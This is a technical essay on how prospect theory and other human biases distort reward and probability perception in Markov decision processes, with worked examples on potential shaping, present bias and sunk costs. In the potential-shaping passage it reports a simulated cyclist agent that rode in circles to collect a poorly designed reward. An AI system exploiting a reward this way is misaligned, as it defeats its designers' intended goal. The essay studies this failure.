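In the editing stage of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory, people simplify gambles before valuing them, for example by combining the probabilities of identical outcomes. Action b then becomes a single outcome of 2.5 with probability 1 and is worth 2.24 however many states the modeller draws. If the person still weights action a's two different outcomes separately, they go back to choosing b.

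The drawback of merging identical outcomes is a sudden jump in value. If one of b's two states rises from 2.5 to 2.51, the outcomes are no longer identical, so the person does not merge them, and the value of b drops from 2.24 to 1.86. Action a now looks better, so improving b makes the person switch to a. This would be a serious flaw in the security problem, because the defender sets these values and an optimiser could exploit the jump, even though real thieves may not behave that way.

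Kahneman and Tversky also assumed that people spot and discard dominated options before valuing the rest. Bernheim and Sprenger report that most economists find this fix unsatisfactory. It also would not help here, because a might yield 5, so the improved b does not dominate it.

Tversky and Kahneman also mention another repair, rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. This gives b the correct value of 2.24, but the value of a still depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into states. If the modeller splits the state worth 5 into two states with probability 0.05 each, the rescaled value of a rises from 2.32 to 2.47.

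Merging equal outcomes and then weighting the rest separately is not quite the 1979 theory, though many writers treat it as such. Wakker calls the formula with separate weights for all outcomes *separable prospect theory*. The original theory does weight outcomes separately if the gamble might pay nothing, or if it mixes a gain with a loss. For a gamble with two possible gains and no chance of getting nothing, it instead treats the smaller gain as certain and weights only the extra amount:

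f(2) + w(0.1) × [f(5) − f(2)] = 1.840 + 0.188 × 2.281 = 2.269.

So under the original theory, a is worth 2.269 and b is worth 2.240, and the person chooses a after all. People often confuse the original formula with the separable one, and Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers published a correction in 2020 after using the separable one by mistake. The original theory also covers at most two non-zero outcomes, so it doesn't define a value for an action that can lead to three states with different non-zero rewards.

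### Cumulative weights

Cumulative prospect theory extends the calculation for a to any number of outcomes. For gains, the person ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The weight of an outcome is then

w(probability of doing at least this well) − w(probability of doing strictly better).

In action a, the outcome 5 has a weight of w(0.1) = 0.188, and the outcome 2 has the remaining 0.812 instead of the 0.703 it would get separately. The weights always add up to 1, because each term cancels part of the next and only w(1) remains. (For losses, the person ranks from the worst outcome upwards, using a separate curve. In a gamble with both gains and losses, the weights can again add up to more or less than 1.)

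Splitting a state no longer changes the gamble's value. If the modeller splits the state worth 5 into two states with probability 0.05 each, their weights are w(0.05) and w(0.1) − w(0.05), which add up to w(0.1). The value also no longer jumps when two equal outcomes move slightly apart, and improving any outcome always raises it. Tversky and Kahneman note that, because of this last property, the cumulative version can no longer explain why people sometimes choose dominated gambles when the dominance is hard to see.

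The reversal in the example barely survives, with the perceived gap in favour of a shrinking from 0.206 to 0.030. A softmax chooser with β = 10 picks a in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 89 per cent under the formula of Wu and colleagues and 12 per cent with correct perception. The reversal also requires a stronger distortion of probabilities. It disappears once κ exceeds about 0.67 with cumulative weights, compared with about 0.77 with separate weights.

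Cumulative weights would also make the optimisation harder to compute. In Wu and colleagues' formula, the weight of a next state depends only on its probability, which the defender cannot change, so their optimisation method treats the weights as constants. With cumulative weights, the same 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.188 if it leads to the best outcome and 0.297 if it leads to the worst. Moving resources between states can change how the states rank and therefore their weights, so the optimiser would have to keep track of every possible ranking.

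### Do people weight outcomes by rank?

Bernheim and Sprenger tested this with lotteries that had three prizes, X, Y and Z. They raised Y slightly and measured how far Z had to fall to leave people indifferent to the change. This reduction shows how much weight people put on Y relative to Z. With separate weights, the size of X should not affect the reduction, but with cumulative weights, the reduction should change when X drops from above Y to below it, because Y then moves up in the ranking. Standard estimates implied changes of 22 to 46 per cent, but the actual changes were within 3 per cent.

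Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, found strongly distorted weights when they used the same kind of measurement with changing probabilities. They therefore reject one possible defence of the cumulative version, that these people weighted probabilities almost correctly.

Separate weights also made a wrong prediction in a further experiment, where Bernheim and Sprenger split one of a lottery's prizes into two nearby prizes. They chose the numbers so that the split should raise the lottery's value under separate weights and cause no jump under cumulative weights, but it lowered the value. They suggest that people weight outcomes separately but also dislike gambles with more outcomes, because these are harder to understand.

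Wakker disputes most of this. He argues that the options differed too little for people to care, so the experiments captured rules of thumb rather than preferences. His earlier study with Diecidue and Zeelenberg used differences of at least 20 euros and mainly supported weighting by rank, though it also found violations. He adds that a dislike of options with many outcomes does not remove the absurd valuations that separate weights produce. The arithmetic behind this last point seems right to me, since the total weight grows without limit as states are divided more finely, but it does not show that people weight by rank.

 

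Both sides value action b at 2.24, since even Bernheim and Sprenger treat two equal prizes in a lottery as a single prize. The predicted choice therefore depends on the value of action a, which is 2.07 with separate weights, predicting b, and 2.27 with cumulative weights, predicting a.

*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) offers an alternative that does not weight probabilities. The person calculates expected utility correctly and then subtracts a cost that depends only on how the probability is divided among different prizes. A sure reward has no cost, and equal prizes count as one, so the number of states does not matter. The cost can still jump when two equal prizes become slightly different, as the value does with merging, but this jump is deliberate because it matches the effect of splitting a prize. With f as the utility function, a is worth 2.069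 minus the cost and b is worth 2.240. Someone who dislikes complexity would therefore choose b, and the mistake in the example would disappear.

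## What the distortion does over many steps

In the two-action example, the person earns 0.2 less reward by choosing a instead of b. Over many steps, the same distortion can reduce the total reward by much more than that or not at all, depending on where the actions lead and on what the person distorts. They might distort only the next reward, each reward in a plan, or the plan's total reward.

### Three models of a person who chooses repeatedly

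Suppose someone can take 3 now and 3 at the next step, or take nothing now and 6.5 at the next step. Nothing is random, and without discounting it is better to wait, by 0.5. With f(x) = x^0.88, the three models value the options as follows:

| Who is choosing | 3, then 3 | 0, then 6.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with true perception | 6 | 6.5 | Wait |
| Myopic person, distorting the next reward | 2.63 | 0 | Take the 3 |
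| Planner, distorting each reward | 5.26 | 5.19 | Take the 3 |
| Planner, distorting the total | 4.84 | 5.19 | Wait |

Wu and colleagues model the person as myopic. Here the distortion does not cause the mistake, since a myopic person with perfect perception would compare 3 with 0 and also take the 3.

The planner in the third row looks ahead but adds up felt rewards instead of true ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model this person by putting f inside the Bellman equation:

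V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [f(R(s, a, s′)) + γV(s′)].

Maximizing the perceived reward over many steps is the same as solving an ordinary MDP whose reward is f(R). A person who plans this way already looks far enough ahead, so perceiving the reward correctly would fix their mistake.

The two models are closely related. Chan and colleagues also model short-sightedness by limiting how many rounds of the Bellman calculation the person runs. With one round, the person cares only about the immediate reward, so the myopic person is a planner with a horizon of one step. Present bias, covered in the next section, lies between the two models.

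For both models, the modeller can use the Bellman equation as usual. The perceived rewards determine a policy, either by comparing actions state by state or by solving the equation above. The modeller then evaluates that policy with the true rewards. The loss is the shortfall from the best policy.

The person in the last row adds up the true rewards and then distorts the sum. When nothing is random, this person never makes a mistake, because an increasing f keeps the totals in the right order. But this model is by far the hardest of the three to solve when outcomes are random.

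### Why a planner goes wrong without any risk

When every reward is certain, a one-step choice depends only on the order of the rewards. A planner adds up rewards over several steps, so their sizes matter too. The function x^0.88 flattens as x grows, so it shrinks one large reward more than it shrinks several small ones with the same total. The planner therefore tends to favour options that spread reward over many steps.

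The reversal above occurs only when the exponent is below about 0.90, and 0.88 is just under that limit. Discounting does not remove the reversal. Waiting is truly better whenever γ is above about 0.86, but the distorted planner takes the two 3s at every γ up to 1.

This preference for spreading also makes the prediction depend on the step length. A reward of 10 a day for a week feels like 53.1 in total if the modeller uses daily steps, but the same 70 feels like 42.0 if the modeller uses a single weekly step. Splitting one state into several caused a similar problem for probability weights, but f causes this one, so cumulative weights would not help.

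The distortion leaves many optimal plans unchanged. For example, relaxing is still Sam's best plan when every reward the planner uses is raised to the power 0.88. With γ = 0.9, relaxing forever from the healthy state has a perceived value of 48.4, compared with 46.2 for partying once before relaxing.

### Do two states protect a planner?

Lee and colleagues' first theorem, explained in the previous section, covers one-step problems with certain rewards. Their second theorem extends it to any number of steps, provided that the MDP has only two states. According to this theorem, a planner with distorted rewards and probabilities has the same optimal policy as one who sees the true MDP.

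The choice between earning 3 then 3 and earning 0 then 6.5 is a counterexample. In the first state, the person can stay and earn 3, or move to the second state and earn nothing. Every action in the second state earns 6.5 and keeps the person there. Over two steps, the best plan is to move, but the distorted planner stays. The weighting function has no effect here because all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

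The curve x^0.88 does not meet the paper's own definition of a value distortion, which requires a slope of at most 1 just above zero, because its slope becomes infinite there. The curve that Chan and colleagues use for gains, log(1 + x), does meet the definition, and it shows the reversal much more clearly, with the two 3s feeling like 2.77 in total and the 6.5 feeling like 2.01.

The discrepancy comes from an assumption in the appendix's proof. The proof works backwards from the last step and drops the immediate rewards at each earlier step, taking them to be zero "by our problem formulation assumption". The theorem does not state this assumption, and the reference to the section containing it is broken. If reward comes only at the end, the planner has no rewards to add up across steps. With two states, only the chance of finishing in the better one matters, and an increasing distortion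 function does not change which action gives the best chance.

Even this narrower result holds only if the weights of the two states add up to 1. Cumulative weights add up to 1 for gains, but the separate weights used by Wu and colleagues do not. Suppose the final states are worth 2.51 and 2.50, and the person can either go to the second for certain or toss a coin between them. The coin toss is slightly better. With κ = 0.6 and separate weights, the toss feels worth only 2.08, even to a person who sees the outcomes correctly, so they take the sure 2.50.

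According to the third theorem, distorted probabilities can change the optimal policy when there are three states, two steps and correctly perceived rewards. For example, a person starts in a state worth 2.5, where action b is to stay put and action a is the same gamble between 5 and 2 as before. The first step's reward is the same for both actions, so only the second step's reward affects the choice. With cumulative weights, a feels worth 2 + 0.188 × 3 = 2.56, so the person gives up a sure 2.5 for a gamble that is actually worth 2.3.

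The three theorems don't support the conclusion Lee and colleagues draw from them, that the gap between the perceived and the true optimal policy increases with the number of states and the length of the horizon. Their one-step problems have no risky rewards, and chance first affects rewards at the second step. The example for the third theorem is a one-step gamble whose reward arrives one step late. The counterexample to the second theorem shows that a planner can go wrong with two states, two steps and no randomness.

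### Changes that do not affect a planner

Some distortions are harmless over any number of steps. If a person perceives every reward as twice or half its true size, every plan's value changes by the same factor, so the best plan stays the best.

A less obvious case is potential shaping, the earlier change that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move and leaves a softmax planner's choices alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it also preserves the optimal policies of the MDP. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short version of the proof. Over the first two steps, the additions are

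[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term vanishes as T grows. The second depends only on where the person starts, so it is the same for every policy.

A person's feelings about progress might take the form of potential shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Klassen (2016) illustrates what goes wrong when they do not. A cyclist loses 1 with each move and gets 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1, so the cyclist does better by repeating it than by reaching the goal. Potential shaping would also subtract 3 for each move away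 from the goal, so the round trip would lose 2, as it does under the original rewards. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

With discounting, some moves in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop generates none. The guarantee is only that the discounted sum of shaping rewards is the same for every policy, so an agent cannot increase it by looping.

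The guarantee can also fail when the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on where the person finishes, so it can change the best plan unless Φ is the same in every possible final state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* avoids this by requiring Φ to be zero in terminal states. The condition matters in Wu and colleagues' problem because the defender counts rewards over a fixed number of steps.

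Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to the rewards of moves guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies whatever the MDP's probabilities and rewards are. Other changes may be harmless in a particular MDP, as x^0.88 is for Sam.

For a distortion f that depends only on the size of the reward, this leaves very little room. Take two consecutive steps with rewards x and y. Giving up a small amount δ at the first step in return for δ/γ at the second does not change the true value. The felt value changes by about

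−δ f′(x) + γ (δ/γ) f′(y) = δ [f′(y) − f′(x)],

where f′ is the slope of f. If the slopes at x and y differ, the planner will accept some trades of this kind that make them worse off. So a smooth f is safe in every MDP only if it is a straight line with a positive slope. (Adding a constant d to every reward is itself a case of potential shaping, with Φ = −d/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that the person can end early, the constant can change their choices, because it rewards them for carrying on.)

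### How much a planner can lose

If perceived and true rewards are close, a planner cannot lose much. Suppose that they differ by at most ε for every action in every state. Under any fixed policy, the perceived and true values then differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Let π* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the one that looks best to the person. The argument takes three steps:

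1. The perceived value of π* is at least its true value minus ε/(1 − γ).
2. The perceived value of π̂ is at least the perceived value of π*, because the person chose π̂.
3. The true value of π̂ is at least its perceived value minus ε/(1 − γ).

Together, these mean that the person loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true value. Over H undiscounted steps, the same argument gives 2εH.

Because of the factor 1/(1 − γ), small errors can cause large losses for someone who looks far ahead. The loss is at most 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, Sam loses 13.75 points by partying on every healthy weekend, so a planner can choose that policy only if the error is at least 13.75/20, or about 0.69 points. If Sam undervalues a healthy weekend of relaxing by 0.69 and overvalues both the party and a sick weekend of relaxing by the same amount, the two policies feel equally good, at about 53.1 each.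 With any larger error of this kind, Sam parties on every healthy weekend and loses the full 13.75 points.

The limit is usually far above the actual loss. In the choice between rewards of 3 then 3 and rewards of 0 then 6.5, the largest error is 6.5 − 5.19 = 1.31, which gives a limit of 5.23 over two steps, but the planner loses only 0.5. Much of this gap arises because the limit counts an overall shrinkage of rewards as error, although shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change the planner's choices. If the modeller first multiplies all the felt rewards by 1.21, the largest error falls to 0.22 and the limit to 0.87. The planner is misled by the curvature of f, which ε captures much better when measured after the best rescaling.

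The limit also covers distorted probabilities if the planner distorts them only when judging the next reward and uses the true ones to predict where an action leads. Then ε is the largest gap between the true and the perceived expected immediate reward. For actions a and b, the gaps are 0.23 and 0.64.

The distortion can cause worse problems if the planner also applies the weights to the future term of the Bellman equation. Separate weights need not add up to 1, and their sum then acts as an extra discount factor. With κ = 0.6 and two equally likely next states, the sum is 0.83, so a γ of 0.9 acts like 0.75. With four equally likely next states, the sum is 1.16 and γ acts like 1.04. Each step then counts for more than the one before, and an endless stream of small rewards has infinite perceived value. This is a strong reason not to use separate weights when modelling someone who plans ahead.

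Lee and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction, but for a different quantity. Their "human MDP" has the same states and actions as the real one, but the person's perception distorts both the rewards and how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The paper is about what it calls black swans, which are rare, very bad events that a person considers impossible and whose severity they underestimate. One example is the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, which Lee and colleagues attribute to investors misperceiving a situation that had not changed.

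The fourth theorem has two parts. As the person gathers more experience, their estimate of a policy's value converges to the value in the human MDP. But the gap between that value and the true one stays above a limit of the order of

[(M − m) p_min − m p_max] (M − m) C / M².

Here M is the largest possible loss, m is the loss beyond which the person underrates severity by more than C, and p_min and p_max are the lower and upper limits on the probability of a black swan. The formula is meaningful only if the first bracket is positive, which requires m to be less than half of M. More data does not correct the misperception, because the person perceives the data through the same distortion.

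However, this is a gap between two valuations of the same policy, and it need not reduce the reward the person receives. Someone who feels every reward at half its size misjudges the value of every policy by half and still picks the best one. Turning the theorem into a limit on lost reward would require showing that the misperception changes the person's choice. The theorem also requires people to ignore rare losses, whereas under Tversky and Kahneman's curve people give rare losses too much weight. In the paper's own insurance example, people likewise overpay to avoid a 1 per cent risk.

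### Errors that cancel

No limit in terms of ε exists for the myopic person. Sam loses 13.75 points through myopia even when ε is zero. Distortion can add to such a loss or reduce it, and the two-action example can go either way. Suppose that one of the two actions also leads to a certain reward of 1 at the following step, without discounting. The table gives each greedy person's choice and the true total that they can expect:

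| Who is choosing | Later reward follows a | Later reward follows b |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, true perception | b, 2.5 | b, 3.5 |
| Myopic, distorted | a, 3.3 | a, 2.3 |
| Planner, distorted | a, 3.3 | b, 3.5 |

The myopic people ignore the later reward, so each makes the same choice in both columns. If the reward follows a, the distortion leads the myopic person to choose the action that is best in the long run, and they end up 0.8 better off than a myopic person with perfect perception. If it follows b, they are 1.2 worse off, six times the one-step loss. The planner with the same distortion chooses the better action in both cases, because the later reward outweighs the small error in comparing a and b.

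If the later reward is as likely to follow one action as the other, the distortion lowers the myopic person's reward by 0.2 on average, as in the one-step problem. We can therefore expect cancellation only where the distortion tends to favour actions that lead to better later rewards. Nothing in prospect theory makes this likely, since the felt value of an outcome depends on its size and probability, not on what follows it.

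The proportional rule weakens all these effects, as it did for a single step. When the later reward comes after a, the distorted person can expect 2.92 and the undistorted person 2.88.

In principle, a distortion can cancel myopia completely. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) is the best achievable value from state s, then in the shaped MDP the best achievable value is zero everywhere. The immediate reward of each action then already includes everything that matters about the future. For Sam, whose best values are 60 when healthy and 50 when sick, the shaped rewards are:

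| State | Relax | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | −2.5 |
| Sick | 0 | −5.1 |

A myopic Sam who felt these rewards would relax every time and lose nothing. The shortfalls of 2.5 and 5.1 equal the long-run reward Sam loses by partying once. An extra 9 points of dread about starting the next weekend sick would be enough to make Sam relax, since that is the discounted difference between the two states' values.

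These perceived rewards differ from the true ones by up to 10.5 points. A planner with errors of that size could in theory lose 210 points, but these errors are a case of potential shaping, so a planner would lose nothing either. The size of a distortion therefore poorly predicts the harm it does, for both planners and myopic people.

### Distorting the total

The remaining model applies prospect theory to the total reward of a sequence. For example, a gambler might judge an evening by its final winnings rather than by each bet. Lepel and Barakat's *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses cumulative weights and studies how to find the best policy for such a person over a fixed number of steps. This policy may need both to choose actions at random and to remember past rewards, neither of which is necessary in an ordinary MDP.

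The outcome distortion alone can create the need for memory. As before, someone with f(x) = x^0.88 prefers a sure 2.5 to an even chance of 5.10 or nothing. But if they have already collected 100, taking the sure 2.5 makes the total feel like 58.81, and gambling makes it feel like 58.83 on average, so they gamble. At totals this large, f is almost straight over the range of the gamble. The state and the available actions are the same in both cases, and only the past rewards differ.

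Lepel and Barakat prove that, besides the current state and the time, the person needs to remember only the total reward so far. A modeller can therefore include this total in the state, but this makes the problem considerably larger. Over ten weekends, with whole-number rewards between −1 and 10 per weekend, Sam's running total could have as many as 111 values, which would turn the two states into 222.

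The need for randomness comes from the probability weights. In Lepel and Barakat's example, action A gives a reward of 1 for certain, and action B gives 1.5 or nothing with equal probability. The person sees the amounts correctly but weights probabilities with a function that turns 0.1 into 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1.

| Policy | Chance of 1.5 | Felt value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
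| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| B with probability 0.2, otherwise A | 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.95 |

Mixing appeals to this person because it gives them a 10 per cent chance of the top prize, which they greatly overrate, and usually leaves them with a sure 1. They also give up less true reward than they would by always choosing B. But they have to be able to commit to the coin's result, because if the coin comes up A, they face the original choice again, and B feels better to them than A.

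Lepel and Barakat built this weighting function for this example. With the curve that Wu and colleagues use, always choosing A would feel best, and the person would make no mistake. The example therefore proves that randomising can be necessary, but it doesn't prove that real people would often want to do it.

Their second example uses the same weighting function and shows why the Bellman equation fails. The person first receives 1 or nothing, with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. A total of x feels worth 1 − exp(−x/2). Bäuerle and Rieder showed in 2014 that with an exponential curve like this one and no probability weights, the best policy doesn't need to remember earlier results. With the weights, the best policy that doesn't depend on the first result gambles 40 per cent of the time and has a felt value of 0.616. A policy that takes the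 sure 1 after receiving nothing, and gambles 40 per cent of the time after receiving 1, has a higher felt value of 0.625.

The figure of 40 per cent gives the person exactly a 10 per cent chance of the highest total, 3, and the weighting function stops being steep at 10 per cent. If a good start had a probability of only one quarter, the person would have to gamble 80 per cent of the time after a good start to reach the same 10 per cent. That probability should no longer matter once the good start has happened. The best choice changes even though the state, the time left and the running total are the same.

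The Bellman equation assumes that the best choice from each point onwards does not depend on what might have happened instead. This assumption fails for a person who weights the probabilities of final totals, because the weight of each total depends on every branch of the plan. Adding the running total to the state does not remove this dependence.

Lepel and Barakat instead improve the policy gradually. Their method simulates many sequences, estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the felt value of the total, and adjusts the policy to increase that value. They prove that it converges to policies that no small change would noticeably improve, but these need not be the best overall. A modeller can avoid the difficulty by applying prospect theory to each period separately and adding up the results, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues did in 2021. This restores a form of the Bellman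 equation, but it describes a person who judges each period on its own and who may again prefer two 3s to a single 6.5.

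## Which biases can be written as a distorted reward

Prospect theory covers misjudged outcomes and probabilities, but people also put off unpleasant tasks, stick with bad projects because of what they have already spent, and expect chance to favour them. Chan and colleagues model many biases in one framework to study how much behaviour reveals about a person's goals. They take an unbiased planner's Bellman equation, in short V = max Σ T(r + γV), and change one part of it at a time. The last column of the table adds to their catalogue by showing whether a single pair of functions f and w, fixed in advance, can reproduce the bias in every MDP.

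| Part changed | Bias | Change | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale | f(r) replaces r | Yes |
| Maximum | Random error | A softmax average replaces the maximum | No |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Tⁿ, rescaled to sum to 1 | Only with two outcomes and one step |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | T × exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled | No |
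| Sum of present and future | Caring only about the peak | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | No |
| Discounting | Myopia | A lower γ, or only h rounds of the calculation | Only if γ = 0 or h = 1 |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV | No |

The test has to cover every MDP because a suitable reward exists for almost any bias in a single one. Suppose a biased planner values action a in state s at Q̃(s, a), and let Ṽ(s) be the highest of these values in s. Define the reward

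r′(s, a) = Q̃(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Ṽ(s′).

An unbiased planner given the reward r′ adds back the discounted future value, gets Q̃(s, a) for every action, and so makes the same choices. But r′ depends on the values of later states, so a change elsewhere in the MDP can change r′.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result about rewards that depend on the transition probabilities, such as a penalty for entering any state from which the agent cannot return to the start. For a single maze, a modeller can list those states and attach an ordinary penalty to each. But the list differs between mazes, so no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in all of them.

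Random error cannot be written as a distorted reward, even in a single MDP. If two actions are both optimal, any mixture of them is also optimal, so no reward can make one particular mixture the only optimal policy. The model therefore needs a separate choice rule to represent random error.

### Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale

Chan and colleagues model the perceived reward as log(1 + r) for gains and −c log(1 + |r|) for losses, where c sets the strength of loss aversion. Gains of 10, 100 and 1,000 feel like 2.4, 4.6 and 6.9. An even chance of winning 10 or losing 8 is worth 1 on average, but with c = 2 it feels like −1.0, so the person turns it down. Neither calculation depends on the rest of the MDP, so the same f applies throughout.

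A distorted reward works only for someone who judges each reward separately. Skalse and Abate prove that if two reward functions rank all possible sequences in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Distorting the reward from each bet therefore cannot reproduce the preferences of a gambler whose perceived value is the evening's total raised to the power 0.88. A tree-shaped MDP can be an exception because only one path leads to each state, so the reward there can reflect everything that came before.

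### Present bias

A person with present bias multiplies the cost of the next step by b and leaves later costs as they are. They choose the action with the lowest value of

b × c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) C(s′),

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and C(s′) is the cost they expect from the next state onwards. With b = 1, this is an ordinary planner. As b grows, later costs matter less and less compared with the next one, and the person approaches the myopic person of Wu and colleagues.

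*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) illustrates the bias with the economist George Akerlof's story of a parcel he kept putting off sending. Suppose that sending it takes 20 points of effort, each day of delay adds a loss of 5 points, and b = 1.5. Sending it today feels like 1.5 × 20 = 30 and sending it tomorrow feels like 20 + 5 = 25, so he waits. The next day he faces the same comparison. If he must send it by the tenth day, he ends up 45 points worse off than if he had sent it on the first.

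The factor b has to apply only to the present, because multiplying every cost by b would change no choices. The effort of sending the parcel must therefore feel like 20 in advance and 30 on the day. A fixed reward function cannot assign both costs to the same action.

The difference shows up when people change their plans. Kleinberg and Oren give an example with three routes to a goal, each with three steps. The first route takes 16 + 2 + 2 units of effort, the second 8 + 8 + 8 and the third 8 + 2 + 16. The second and third share their first step. With b = 2, the next step feels twice as hard as it is, so the routes feel like 36, 32 and 34, and the person sets out on the second. After one step, the rest of that route feels like 2 × 8 + 8 = 24, while switching to the third feels like 2 × 2 + 16 = 20. The person switches, although nothing unexpected has happened, and the whole trip takes 26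 units of effort when the first route would have taken 20.

The hyperbolic formula in the catalogue does not produce such reversals. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but take the 100 dollars when day 30 comes. Present bias with b above 1.1 predicts this. But the formula of Chan and colleagues computes today's value from the value on day 30, so the person already plans to make the choice they will make on day 30.

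### Sunk-cost bias

*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) models agents with both present bias and sunk-cost bias, the tendency to carry on because of what one has already spent. An agent that gives up feels a penalty of λ times what it has already spent.

One example is a yoga class that takes 10 points of effort and brings a long-term benefit of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1 point now and another 2 at the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 now and nothing later. The best plan is to buy the basic membership and attend the class, which leaves the person 6 points ahead.

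Suppose b = 2 and there is no sunk-cost bias. The basic membership has a perceived cost of 2 × 1 + 12 = 14 and the deluxe membership has one of 2 × 4 + 10 = 18, so the person buys the basic membership. When it is time for the class, going has a perceived cost of 2 × 12 = 24 and a benefit of 19, so they stay at home.

Adding a sunk-cost charge with λ = 1/2 does not make them go to the class, because staying at home now feels like −0.5 but going still feels like −5. With a deluxe membership, they would go, because staying at home would feel like −2 and going would feel like 19 − 20 = −1.

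The charge for stopping depends on total past spending, K, which the state in an ordinary MDP need not record. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a slot machine that pays 10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs 3 and the second costs 4, so on average a gambler gains 0.33 from the first and loses 0.67 on the second. A gambler with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round feels a charge of 1 for stopping, which is worse than an average loss of 0.67, and so plays again. If the first round had cost only 1, the charge would be 0.33 and the gambler would stop.

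Both gamblers face the same odds and the same price for the second round, yet they choose differently. The modeller can account for this difference by adding K to the state, so that stopping has an ordinary reward of −λK. Even then, the gambler does not plan in the standard way, because they count this charge when deciding whether to stop now but leave it out when estimating future rewards.

Adding K can also make the problem much larger, since n optional expenses can produce up to 2ⁿ different totals. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a person who foresees their own sunk-cost bias is at least as hard as counting the ways to pack a bag within a weight limit, which has no known efficient exact method.

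### Naive and sophisticated people

The formula for present bias leaves open how the person arrives at C(s′), the cost they expect later. A *naive* person assumes that they will be unbiased from the next step onwards. A *sophisticated* person correctly predicts that the bias will return. In the gym example, the two feel the same immediate costs but behave differently:

| Person | Membership | Goes to the class? | True payoff |
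|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Basic | Yes | 6 |
| Present bias, naive | Basic | No | −1 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | None | No | 0 |
| Both biases, naive | Basic | No | −1 |
| Both biases, sophisticated | Deluxe | Yes | 5 |

A sophisticated person with only present bias knows they would skip the class with either membership, so they buy neither. A sophisticated person with both biases buys the deluxe membership because they know the fear of wasting 4 points will make them go.

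Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, compare the two types more generally. Suppose a task costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and b = 2, so an immediate cost feels twice as large. On Thursday, the naive person compares 2 with 1.5 and waits. On Friday, they compare 3 with 2.25 and wait again. The sophisticated person foresees the second delay, compares 2 with 2.25, and does the task on Thursday. But if Friday were the deadline, both would wait, because the sophisticated person still has the bias despite knowing about it.

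For tasks with costs, a sophisticated person's cost is never more than b times the minimum, while a naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider people who know that they are biased but misjudge b. If they overestimate b, their cost is at most the minimum multiplied by their estimate of b, but if they underestimate it, their cost can be as high as a fully naive person's.

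When there are rewards to collect, a sophisticated person can do worse than a naive one. Suppose someone with b = 2 can take a reward of 3 on Thursday, 5 on Friday or 8 on Saturday. The naive person waits on Thursday, expecting to get the 8, but takes the 5 on Friday because it then feels like 10. The sophisticated person foresees this, so on Thursday they take the 3, which feels like 6, rather than wait for the 5. A naive person always collects at least 1/b of the best total, whereas a sophisticated person may collect an exponentially small share of it.

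To predict what a planner does, the modeller therefore needs to know how the planner expects to act in future, as well as the perceived immediate reward. Wu and colleagues can leave this expectation out of their model only because its agents do not look ahead.

### Optimism, control and short horizons

An optimist in the catalogue thinks transitions to better outcomes are more likely than they are. With ω = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Sam believes the chance of being healthy the weekend after a party is 77 per cent, when it is really 50 per cent. Sam parties every healthy weekend and expects a total of 72.2 points instead of the true 46.25.

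This optimism makes Sam party by changing the expected future, so putting it into the immediate reward alone misses most of its effect. The perceived reward of partying while healthy rises from 8 to 9.07, and that of relaxing while sick rises from 0.5 to 0.71. A planner with only these changes would still relax, because partying once would be worth 58.7, compared with 60 for relaxing throughout.

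The formula for r′ gives rewards that reproduce Sam's behaviour, including 11.2 for a healthy party and 2.4 for relaxing while sick. These figures would change if people recovered from illness more quickly, even if parties stayed the same.

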